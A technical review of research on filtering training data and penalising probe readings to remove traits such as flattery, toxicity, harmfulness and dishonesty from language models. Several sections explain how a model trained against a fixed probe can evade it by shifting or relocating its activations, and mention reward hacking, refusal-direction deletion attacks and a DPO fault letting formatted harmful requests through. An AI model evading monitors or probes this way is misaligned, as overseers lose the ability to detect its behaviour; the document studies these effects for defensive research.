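Weighted losses are much older than language models. Importance weighting is a standard statistical technique for when the examples come from one distribution p but the trainer cares about another distribution q. Multiplying each example's loss by q(x)/p(x) makes the average weighted loss under p equal to the average unweighted loss under q. Pollsters correct unrepresentative samples in the same way. In the late 2010s, machine learning researchers took up group-robust training to combat spurious correlations. In this method, the trainer sorts the examples into groups, such as positive reviews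 with and without a mention of ambiance, and during training keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

Both techniques have a weakness in large networks. A network that can fit every example perfectly reaches zero loss under any set of positive weights, so the weights affect the course of training but not necessarily the final network. Group-robust training therefore tends to need early stopping or strong regularisation (penalties that keep the network from fitting every detail). Weights are more useful in a fine-tuning run that passes through its data once, because such a run is usually far from a perfect fit.

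### How to score an example

The available scores differ mainly in how much information about training they use. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compares several and shows how the ones that need little compute follow from one that needs much more.

The cheapest, Vector Filter, is the projection of a training response on the concept direction v:

$$s_{\text{VF}} = v^\top a(x, y)$$

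where a(x, y) is the activation when the starting model reads prompt x with response y. Its drawback is that it ignores what the model would have written anyway. Suppose a training response has a projection of 5.0 on a flattery direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 4.8. Vector Filter gives a score of 5.0, although the model has almost nothing to learn about flattery from this example. Projection difference, which comes from Anthropic's work on persona vectors, corrects for this by subtracting the projection of the model's own answer y′:

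$$s_{\text{PD}} = v^\top \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

The score is now 0.2. The price is that the model has to generate an answer to every prompt in the dataset.

Each pair in preference data already contains two responses to compare, so no new responses are needed. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) represents each pair by the difference a(x, y_c) − a(x, y_r) and scores it by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour's direction. Using the cosine prevents pairs from ranking highly merely because their two responses are very different.

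Concept Influence estimates what training on the example would do. Let f_v(x) = v·a(x) be the strength of the concept on a test text. If example z counts slightly more in training, by an amount ε, the weights that minimise the loss move by approximately −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The resulting change in the concept, per unit of ε, is

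$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

with the sign chosen so that a positive score means a stronger concept. Ordinary influence functions have the same form, but they use the loss on one particular test answer in place of f_v, and so they tend to pick out examples that share its wording. Kowal and colleagues illustrate this with a violent answer to a question about revenge, which also mentions identity checks and free speech law. The ordinary version traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence, with a direction for evil, traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

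The cheap scores follow in four steps. Replacing H with the identity matrix discards the curvature and leaves only first derivatives, which is why Kowal and colleagues call the results first-order approximations. The chain rule then splits each gradient at the layer where v lives:

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v^\top J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^\top\, g, \qquad g = \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

The two matrices J come from the earlier approximation for a real training step. Next, replacing their product with the identity matrix leaves −v·g, the example's push along v. In the third step, Kowal and colleagues assume that −g points from the activation on the model's own answer to the activation on the training response. Substituting this difference for −g gives projection difference, and dropping the activation on the model's own answer gives Vector Filter.

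Only the removal of H is a first-order approximation in the usual sense. The other substitutions are assumptions, and setting the product of the J matrices to the identity is the same simplification that made the toy batch too favourable. That simplification probably fails when training on one kind of text changes the model's behaviour on a very different kind. But the simplified methods are much faster. For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142, and Concept Influence took 1,170 even without counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

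### Retraining on what the filter keeps

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues built four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with deliberate mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set, ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to an "evil" trait, and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. Concept Influence removed the trait more effectively than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. The scores that need less compute did well on the opinions and the medical advice, but on the mathematics one of them, Vector Filter, sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, presumably because mathematical mistakes barely activate the direction for evil. Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient-based scores when the training data differs greatly from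 the situations of interest, and the scores that need less compute when the two are similar.

They also ran the reverse experiment, training only on the highest-ranked examples. On the insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the top-ranked part gave about 10. A small part of this dataset therefore causes most of the effect, which is when filtering should work best.

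A more realistic test used OASST1, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, about 2–3% of which is toxic. The base model, Qwen2-7B, had an evil score of 0.5 and scored 38 on MTBench, a test of multi-turn instruction following. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised its evil score to 2.3 and its MTBench score to 67. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked "safest", the model again scored 67 on MTBench, but its evil score rose only to 0.8.

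A twentieth of the data was enough for full capability, but this reflects the redundancy of the dataset at least as much as the quality of the filter. The safety gain is hard to attribute to the filter alone, because a model trained for a twentieth of the steps stays closer to its starting point, which already scored 0.5. All of these scores are also at the very bottom of a 100-point scale. Comparing the filtered model with one trained on a random 5% of the data would separate the effect of choosing examples from the effect of training less.

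### Mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied an unintended fault that appeared in OLMo 2 7B after DPO. The preference data contains 378,341 pairs, with responses from 20 language models and labels from GPT-4o. Before DPO, the model refuses almost all harmful requests. After DPO, it still refuses them when they stand alone, but it sometimes complies if the request ends with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this form, with 100 answers to each, 7.63% of the answers were harmful.

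To find the cause, they collected 150 other prompts that the model complied with only after DPO and only when the formatting instruction was present. For each prompt, they ran a harmful and a harmless answer through the pre-DPO model and took the difference in mean activation at layer 20. They then averaged the 150 differences into one direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the pre-DPO model's activations raised its rate of harmful answers to such prompts from 0 to 29%, but hardly affected its answers to requests without the formatting instruction. The direction is therefore fairly specific to this fault.

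They then ranked all the preference pairs, removed or swapped the top ones, and reran DPO from the start. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS, a gradient-based influence method, and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. These are the percentages of harmful answers after retraining.

| Change to the data | Random pairs | LESS | Activation direction | Toxicity judge |
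|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 3.48 |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 3.61 |
| Swap 3,000 | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| Swap 12,000 | 5.16 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 4.63 |
| Swap 30,000 | 4.96 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that best matched the direction cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%. Removal did not measurably reduce performance in mathematics or instruction following, but swapping lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5% to 68.2%.

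The random column shows that swapping 30,000 random pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 35% and lowered GSM8K to 68.5%. Much of the swap's benefit and almost all of its drop in GSM8K therefore came from reversing 8% of the labels, regardless of which pairs were chosen. The effect of removal is easier to attribute to the choice of pairs, because removing random pairs did very little.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than the effect. Xiao and Aranguri computed their error margins by resampling the test prompts, so the margins don't include variation between training runs, which seems considerable. The three random removals ended between 6.67% and 8.18%, and swapping 12,000 random pairs worked better than swapping the 12,000 that best matched the direction. For small removals, the toxicity judge and LESS both worked better than the activation direction.

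Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking the dataset costs $30 with the direction, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. But these figures leave out the cost of building the direction. To find their 150 prompts, they generated 8,000, sampled 100 answers to each from both models with and without the formatting instruction, and had a language model rate them. This required 3.2 million answers, more than four times the number in the preference dataset. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so only the judge avoids this expense. The direction becomes cheap when someone reuses it on many datasets or finds the prompts with less effort.

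Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the company's own account of the study, summarises the top-ranked pairs, which look mislabelled. In one, a user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the poem is labelled as better than the refusal. At the other end of the ranking, a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's programme is labelled as the better response. Most of these requests are vulgar or silly rather than dangerous, so the model seems to have learned a general willingness to follow detailed instructions that extended to worse requests. The pairs also came disproportionately from a few of the 20 source models. Dropping all pairs from four of these models, selected with a variant of the same score, cut the behaviour to 1.17% without loss on GSM8K.

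### Masking single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text when a concept occupies only a few sentences in each. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering individual tokens during pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. Medical knowledge was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that models of this size can't acquire. They tested two methods. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. With removal, the model also does not learn to predict them, and a placeholder replaces each one in the text.

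Rathi and Radford obtained the token labels from an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones, of which 600 remained after they discarded unreliable descriptions. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four standard deviations above their mean. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active at all, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. Running the SAE over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and fitted a linear probe to it on a small language model. They chose a model that reads text in both directions because whether a word like "virus" is medical can depend on what follows.

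At equal damage to medical ability, models trained with token filtering kept more of their knowledge of biology than models trained with document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model had the medical loss that an unfiltered model would reach with about 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models performed near chance. The factor of 7,000 calls for some caution because it seems to extend the trend line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does in the usual training recipe, their largest model used only about 900 times the compute of their smallest.

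The filter also held up against an attacker who fine-tunes the model on medical text. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens of such text as undoing RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many as undoing RMU. The difference between token removal and loss masking suggests that a model learns something from text it only reads as context.

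Models trained with medical tokens removed could still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, they refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. The explanation wouldn't apply to a concept like toxicity, because toxic sentences consist of ordinary words that the model has seen elsewhere. It is also unclear which tokens to mask to prevent flattery, which depends on what a whole response says to a particular user.

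### Filtering the model's own responses

In reinforcement learning the training data is what the model itself has just written, so a filter has to work during the run. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, add one to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that collects a buffer of sampled responses, called rollouts, and then updates the model on them. For each rollout they compute the gradient of the PPO loss and take its inner product with the mean gradient on a validation set of good worked solutions. A negative product means that training on the rollout would make those solutions less likely. They discard such rollouts, and weight the others by

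$$w_i = \frac{\text{score}_i}{\text{mean score of the rollouts kept}}$$

so that the average weight stays at 1.

The small model Rho-1B answered 46.1% of GSM8K problems correctly, up from 40.3% with ordinary PPO. Across five models and three reported benchmarks, the improvement over the baselines was statistically significant in 36 of 45 settings. Discarding rollouts at random worked worse, as did filtering without reweighting. Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained faulty reasoning, such as a wrong step that happened to lead to the right result.

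The validation set represents good solutions in general rather than one concept, so this is not yet a concept-level method. The set also gives the filter information that ordinary PPO doesn't have. But the score is an influence function with H replaced by the identity, so the gradient of a concept's activation could replace the validation gradient. A trainer could then drop rollouts that push the model toward flattery, for example, though Shu and colleagues did not try this.

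### Working backwards from a desired structure

The methods so far start from the data and estimate what each example would do. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a change they want inside the network and solve for the data weights that would produce it. Let the vector h hold the weights of different kinds of training data, and let μ hold measurements of internal structure, such as how freely the parameters of each attention head can vary without raising the loss. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens.) For small changes,

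$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

Each entry of the matrix χ, called a susceptibility, is the change in one measurement per unit change in one data weight. Wang and Murfet estimate it from many slightly perturbed copies of a trained network, by measuring how a head's contribution to the loss varies together with the loss on a particular token. The smallest change in the data that yields a desired change in structure is then

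$$dh = \chi^{+}\, d\mu_{\text{target}} = \sum_\alpha \frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\,\langle u_\alpha,\, d\mu_{\text{target}}\rangle\, v_\alpha$$

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. The sum runs over matched pairs of a data pattern v_α and a structure u_α, and σ_α measures how strongly the pattern affects the structure. A weakly linked structure requires a large change in the data. If a structure has no link to any pattern, no reweighting of the available data can reach it.

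Wang and Murfet's first experiment studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated phrase. For example, after "the cat … the", a model with this ability predicts "cat". In a language model with 3 million parameters, they identified the tokens most closely linked to induction and multiplied their loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each weight. With a weight of 0, the attention heads responsible for induction almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights they formed sooner, and a weight of 4 often produced three heads, compared with one or two in ordinary training.

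In the second experiment, small networks learned to recognise correctly nested brackets. Every training example fit two rules, proper nesting and a simple count of opening and closing brackets, so only strings left out of the training data could show which rule a network had learned. Theory predicts that training favours whichever solution is less complex in a certain geometric sense, and that the data affects this complexity. Wang and Murfet added strings that should make the nesting rule more complex, and all 100 networks they trained learned to count. Average accuracy on the excluded strings, where only the nesting rule succeeds, fell from 0.31 to 0.004. Strings intended to make counting more complex raised this accuracy to 0.50, but they did so by making the nesting rule simpler and did not make counting more complex.

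The choice of data can therefore affect which of two solutions training reaches, even when both fit the data perfectly, provided the trainer knows how each example affects each solution. Wang and Murfet could measure this because they had trained models that reached each solution. Nobody has shown that the approach works for a trait like flattery in a large model, and the accidental success in the second experiment suggests that the linear equation becomes unreliable once the changes are no longer small.

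### When filtering does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tried to remove seven habits that OLMo 3 7B shows after supervised fine-tuning. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of every question, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They started from the model after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples. They scored every example with a probe, a language model judge, activation differences and EK-FAC (a gradient-based influence method). Then they removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained.

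For most habits, this filtering worked no better than removing the same number of random examples. Only about 0.2% of the documents contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% ranked most responsible for the model's habit of using such phrases left that habit unchanged. Probe-based removal seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that run largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and its scores on all the other habits dropped too. Refusal was the one real exception. It fell when Rosser and Lee filtered out the documents flagged for it, and returned when they added those documents to a dataset of coding problems.

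Poor detectors could explain some of this. The judge's instructions were to ignore the topic and look for signs of deference and hedging, which is poorly suited to finding bold text. But two experiments did not depend on any detector. Rosser and Lee deleted from the training data every pair of asterisks that marked bold text, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. They also trained a model on coding problems alone, and it showed all the habits except refusal, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker.

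The same scoring methods worked when the cause was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment in 18.7% of answers. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered this to 13.9%, while removing examples selected by the probe lowered it to 2.7% and removing those selected by the judge lowered it to zero. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the financial examples than activation differences, 71% against 68%, but left twice as much misalignment, 12.2% against 6.1%. Some of the harmful examples evidently contribute much more to misalignment than others.

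### What might reconcile the results

One possible explanation is that the cause is concentrated in some cases and diffuse in others. If all four examples in the toy batch pushed by (1, 1), any set of weights would give an average of (1, 1), and filtering could only reduce the amount of training. Rosser and Lee saw this pattern when they removed examples in successive steps to reduce the habit of presenting both sides. The habit declined as the dataset shrank, equally fast whether the examples were chosen by the judge or at random. The mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2 and the risky financial advice, by contrast, are distinct groups of examples that push much harder than the rest.

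The type of data, preference pairs or supervised examples, could also matter, but it can't be the main reason, since filtering worked on supervised data for refusal, for the financial advice and for the four mixtures of Kowal and colleagues. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two responses, so what they share, such as the general manner of an assistant, largely cancels out. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates that manner in every example.

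Rosser and Lee favour a third explanation, that most of these habits already exist in the starting model as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings out the whole character. OLMo 3's mid-training data includes instruction-following and reasoning examples, some from the same source as the fine-tuning data. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", its behaviour moved toward the fine-tuned model's on every habit except refusal. Similarly, Kowal and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 base model already followed instructions well, so they used the older Qwen2 for their OASST1 experiment. The explanation also fits the cases where the interventions worked, since OLMo 2 hardly ever gave harmful answers before DPO, and Rathi and Radford's models started with no medical knowledge.

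The theory doesn't explain all the results. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training, filtering worked only somewhat better, mostly for the validation of feelings. In the original setting, a separate test suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model this habit, yet filtering still failed, which also counts against the theory. The measurements may have missed small effects, because the fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3.

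The coding experiment suggests that a trainer can check whether filtering is likely to help before building a detector, by fine-tuning briefly on a part of the data that clearly lacks the trait. If the trait still appears, removing examples of it from the rest of the data is unlikely to help, and the trainer has to act on the model's activations, gradients or reward instead.

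## Adding a probe's output to the loss

When a trait appears even without examples of it in the training data, a trainer can still push against it with a probe penalty. In the simplest version the loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, p(h)$$

where p(h) is the probe's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty compared with the task.

### The push along the probe's direction

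Suppose first that the penalty uses the logit of a linear probe, w·h + b. The logit's gradient with respect to the activation is always w, so the penalty adds the same push of −λw to every example. In the toy batch, let w be the unit vector along the trait axis. The data pushes the activation by (1, 1) on average, and the penalty adds (0, −λ). With λ = 1 the sum is (1, 0), which is the move the trainer wanted. With λ = 1.5 it is (1, −0.5), so the model unlearns the trait while learning the task as fast as before. Putting positive weights on the examples could not make the model unlearn the trait, because none of the four examples pushes away from it.

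The value λ = 1 works here only because the data's push along the trait is also 1. As the model fits its data, the data's push shrinks but the penalty's does not, so the trait coordinate would keep falling. A penalty that levels off avoids this. One example is λp, where p = σ(z) is the probe's probability and z is its logit. Its push is −λp(1−p)w. The factor p(1−p) falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.018 at z = −4, so the push fades once the concept is clearly absent. But the factor is also 0.018 at z = 4, where the concept is clearly present and a push is most needed. A hinge penalty, max(0, 1 + z), pushes with constant force until z falls to −1 and then stops.

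When the model writes the training texts itself, changing the weights also changes which texts it writes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of the penalty accordingly. For a single score z per response and a cost ρ(z), it is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\rho(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\big]$$

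The term with log π makes responses with high probe scores less likely, and it is the only term left when a trainer uses the score as a plain reward. The term with ∇z appears only if the gradient flows through the probe. It lowers a given response's score, and it can do so without making that response less likely.

### Why a low score proves little

A network can satisfy the penalty and keep the behaviour. Suppose the trait coordinate is 2 on flattering responses and 0 on all others, and the probe flags anything above 1. If training lowers the coordinate by 2 everywhere, flattering responses move to 0 and the others to −2, so the probe flags nothing. The later layers can still produce exactly the same text as before just by adjusting an offset. A linear penalty favours this solution because it pushes every activation in the same direction.

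The network can also move the concept to a direction the probe does not read, or encode it in a form no linear probe can read. For example, if a coordinate were +1 or −1 equally often for flattering responses and 0 for other responses, both groups would average 0. A later layer could still recover the concept by squaring the coordinate. Goodfire acknowledges that naive backpropagation through a probe trains the model to evade it, but reports that modified versions have worked in its own experiments.

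The standard test therefore makes two measurements after training. Researchers train a fresh probe on the finished model's activations to see whether the concept is still readable, and they measure the behaviour in the model's outputs. Both are needed because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe can be perfectly accurate even when the model does not use the concept. It can be good for the concept to remain readable, since a model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. But if the fresh probe reads the concept and the behaviour has not changed, training has only stopped the old probe from detecting the concept.

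Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A uniform shift like the one above doesn't change the AUROC, so an old probe can keep a perfect AUROC after its threshold has become useless.

A new probe's failure to find the concept is also ambiguous, and Fel and colleagues order the tests by how much of the original detector they change. The strictest reuses the old probe. The next fits a new linear probe at the same layer, followed by a nonlinear probe there, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model that reads only the inputs or outputs. Results can differ greatly between these tests. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, which removes a concept by making the average activations with and without it equal, to one layer of an image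 model. At that layer, the old probe then had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. Linear probes could detect the concept again within two layers.

### Gradient reversal and the first fresh-probe tests

An obvious response to evasion is to retrain the probe alongside the network. Researchers tried this in the 2010s, when they wanted text classifiers to ignore an author's race or gender. Their usual tool was gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky had introduced in 2015. A classifier c predicts the task label y from the activation h, and an adversary a predicts the protected attribute k from the same activation. Training minimises

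$$L\big(c(h),\, y\big) + L\big(a(g_\lambda(h)),\, k\big)$$

over the network and both classifiers. The layer g_λ passes h through unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The adversary therefore gets better at reading the attribute, while the network below receives the opposite gradient and learns to make the reading harder. Success means that the adversary's accuracy falls to chance. An adversary that was always wrong would reveal as much as one that was always right.

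Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's low accuracy shows that the information has been removed. They trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets, with an adversary that predicted the author's race, approximated by dialect. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy on balanced data, about what guessing would achieve. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. A classifier on a network trained without an adversary reached 64.5%, so gradient reversal had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. One plausible reason is that the network keeps changing while the adversary trains, whereas the new classifier trains on a fixed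 network.

Larger adversaries helped on some tasks and not on others. Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. With an adversarial weight of λ = 5, sentiment accuracy stayed at chance. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score needs an independent check.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found a problem that better tracking would not solve. They proved that a probe can rely on task features even when the concept's own features separate the data perfectly. The proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Take the task and trait coordinates again, and suppose the nearest examples on either side are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe along the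 trait axis separates them with a margin of 1. A probe along the diagonal has a margin of √2, about 1.41, so maximising the margin selects the diagonal. A penalty on that probe pushes against both coordinates equally. With λ = 1 and a unit vector w, it would reduce the toy batch's mean push from (1, 1) to about (0.29, 0.29), which slows learning of both the task and the trait.

For adversarial training, they proved that a network which still uses the concept can give the adversary the same accuracy as a clean one while achieving a larger margin on the task. The proofs assume fixed features with linear layers on top, but experiments with the language model RoBERTa agreed with them. To measure whether a classifier uses a concept, Kumar and colleagues compare its accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation with the accuracy of a classifier that does not use the concept:

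$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{accuracy of the clean classifier}}\,\right|$$

For example, accuracies of 60% and 80% give a score of 0.25. In a task about contradiction between sentences, where negation words were the unwanted clue, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. When applied to a classifier that hardly used negation, adversarial training made it use negation more. A related method, which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction, eventually reduced a clean classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data.

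These results justify scepticism about probes fitted to whatever data is at hand, but they do not show that every probe penalty must fail. The tilt toward the task depends on a correlation in the probe's data, which a trainer can sometimes break by choosing better examples. The adversarial work also aimed to make the concept unreadable, which a trainer who wants different behaviour does not need to do.

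### Frozen and updated probes in language models

Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested the plain penalty with a frozen probe in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, on 10,000 toxic online comments. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. They measured this on 100 prompts with one run per method, so the difference between the two methods is three replies. In a separate experiment with ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 made no consistent difference.

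The design may explain part of this weak effect. The probe was trained on the model's own replies to comments, but during fine-tuning it was applied to a single activation averaged over all the tokens in a batch. The penalty also used the probe's probability, whose gradient shrinks as the probability nears 0 or 1. The old probe's AUROC was 0.942 after training with the penalty, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, and fresh probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz suspect that all the scores fell but stayed in the same order, as in the uniform shift above.

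Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, observed such a shift directly and found a way to keep it from defeating the training. They used two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the refusal direction. At each of 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, a probe scored every token of the answers, and a hinge loss penalized scores above −1. A KL term on ordinary conversations replaced the task loss and limited other changes.

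With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero but the answers remained harmful. The activations for both harmful and benign texts had shifted across the probe's fixed boundary, and the two groups were still easy to tell apart. The version that worked trained the probe further after every model update, using the model's current activations on the same 1,500 labelled responses. The probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees during the run, and harmfulness fell substantially while general benchmark scores stayed close to the original model's. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update worked about as well.

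The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that must all be satisfied. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the checkpoints were chosen for their MASK score.

New linear probes fitted after training could still detect both concepts. Their AUROC for harmfulness was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models, and for dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. However, new probes did just as well on the models trained against frozen probes, and those models' behaviour had hardly improved, so in this experiment only measuring behaviour showed whether the training had worked.

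This result can be compatible with the adversarial work, even though both approaches retrain the probe during the run, because they have different goals. Gradient reversal tries to make texts with and without the attribute indistinguishable. Libon and colleagues push only the model's own answers toward the benign side, so the model can score as benign on an updated probe by writing something harmless and still represent harmful text differently when it reads it.

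The penalty specifies what the model should avoid, but not what it should write instead. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' responses to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other responses looked helpful but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were garbled. This may be because the penalty moves activations on a harmful answer into a region that normally belongs to benign text, and the later layers continue from there. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

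The trained models also resisted an attack that deletes refusal directions. The attack changed their harmfulness scores by −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the standard Llama model's from 0.09 to 0.76. Models that rarely refuse have little refusal to delete, so this is weaker evidence of general robustness than it appears. The runs were also short, and Libon and colleagues leave open whether the method would still work under stronger optimisation.

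### Penalising reliance on a concept

A trainer may not mind that a model represents a concept, provided it doesn't influence a particular decision. A system that screens job applications can represent the applicant's gender without using it. For such cases Fel and colleagues penalise the influence of the concept on an output s(h), such as the score for one class:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu^2\big], \qquad \nu = v^\top \nabla_h s(h)$$

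Here v is the unit vector in the concept direction, and ν is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along v. If the output is 3 times the task coordinate plus 2 times the trait coordinate, ν is 2. Changing that coefficient from 2 to 0 removes the penalty, even though the trait is still in the activation.

They tested this on a version of Waterbirds, an image dataset in which a model has to tell land birds from water birds. In their 2,066 training images, every land bird appears on land and every water bird on water, so a model can fit the labels perfectly using only the background. To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6% with ordinary training of the image model DINOv2, and between 93% and 97.7% with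 various reliance penalties at the last layer. The method depends on someone being able to produce such paired images, because they supply information that the training labels lack.

Small changes to the formula determined whether the concept remained readable. With the penalty above, the old probe could still detect the background almost perfectly. Another version multiplies ν by the concept's strength in the activation, v·h. This product is also zero when v·h is zero, so the network can reduce the penalty by erasing the concept, and in these experiments it did. Images of the same kind of bird on land and on water had nearly identical activations after training.

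When the direction v was fixed, the network began to encode the background along a different one, as it did with a frozen probe. Recomputing v every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. How often to recompute v depends on the learning rate and on how much using the forbidden concept could still improve the network's task performance.

Fel and colleagues also applied a reliance penalty to language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters during DPO, where s(h) is the margin by which the model prefers the chosen response. The penalty reduced sycophancy without changes to the preference data and preserved general capabilities. Refitted linear probes could still detect sycophancy. In a reinforcement learning experiment on reward hacking, letting the gradient flow through the probe's score badly damaged the original probe, although the hacking stopped. A new linear probe restored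 detection.

### Choosing where a concept will sit

All these penalties need a direction that the network has already formed, and they have to follow it when it moves. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead decide before training where a concept will be. They scale every activation ẑ to length 1, so that all activations lie on a sphere, and for a few labelled examples of the concept they add the loss

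$$\Omega_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \hat z^\top v$$

where v is a direction of their choice. The loss is zero when the activation points exactly along v. Another term spreads all examples over the sphere by penalising the average of (ẑ_i·ẑ_j)¹⁰⁰ over pairs. The high power restricts this repulsion to near neighbours. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, and a pair at 0.9 contributes almost nothing.

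Their test networks were tiny autoencoders, which compress a colour into four or five numbers and reconstruct it. They anchored red to the first coordinate using about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, or 0.09%, and trained 60 networks with different random seeds for each experiment. Removing the red direction from the selected network's activations raised the squared error on pure red by 0.284, close to the error of 0.25 from outputting middle grey. The error rose by less than 0.05 on yellow and magenta, which contain red, and did not rise measurably on green, cyan and blue.

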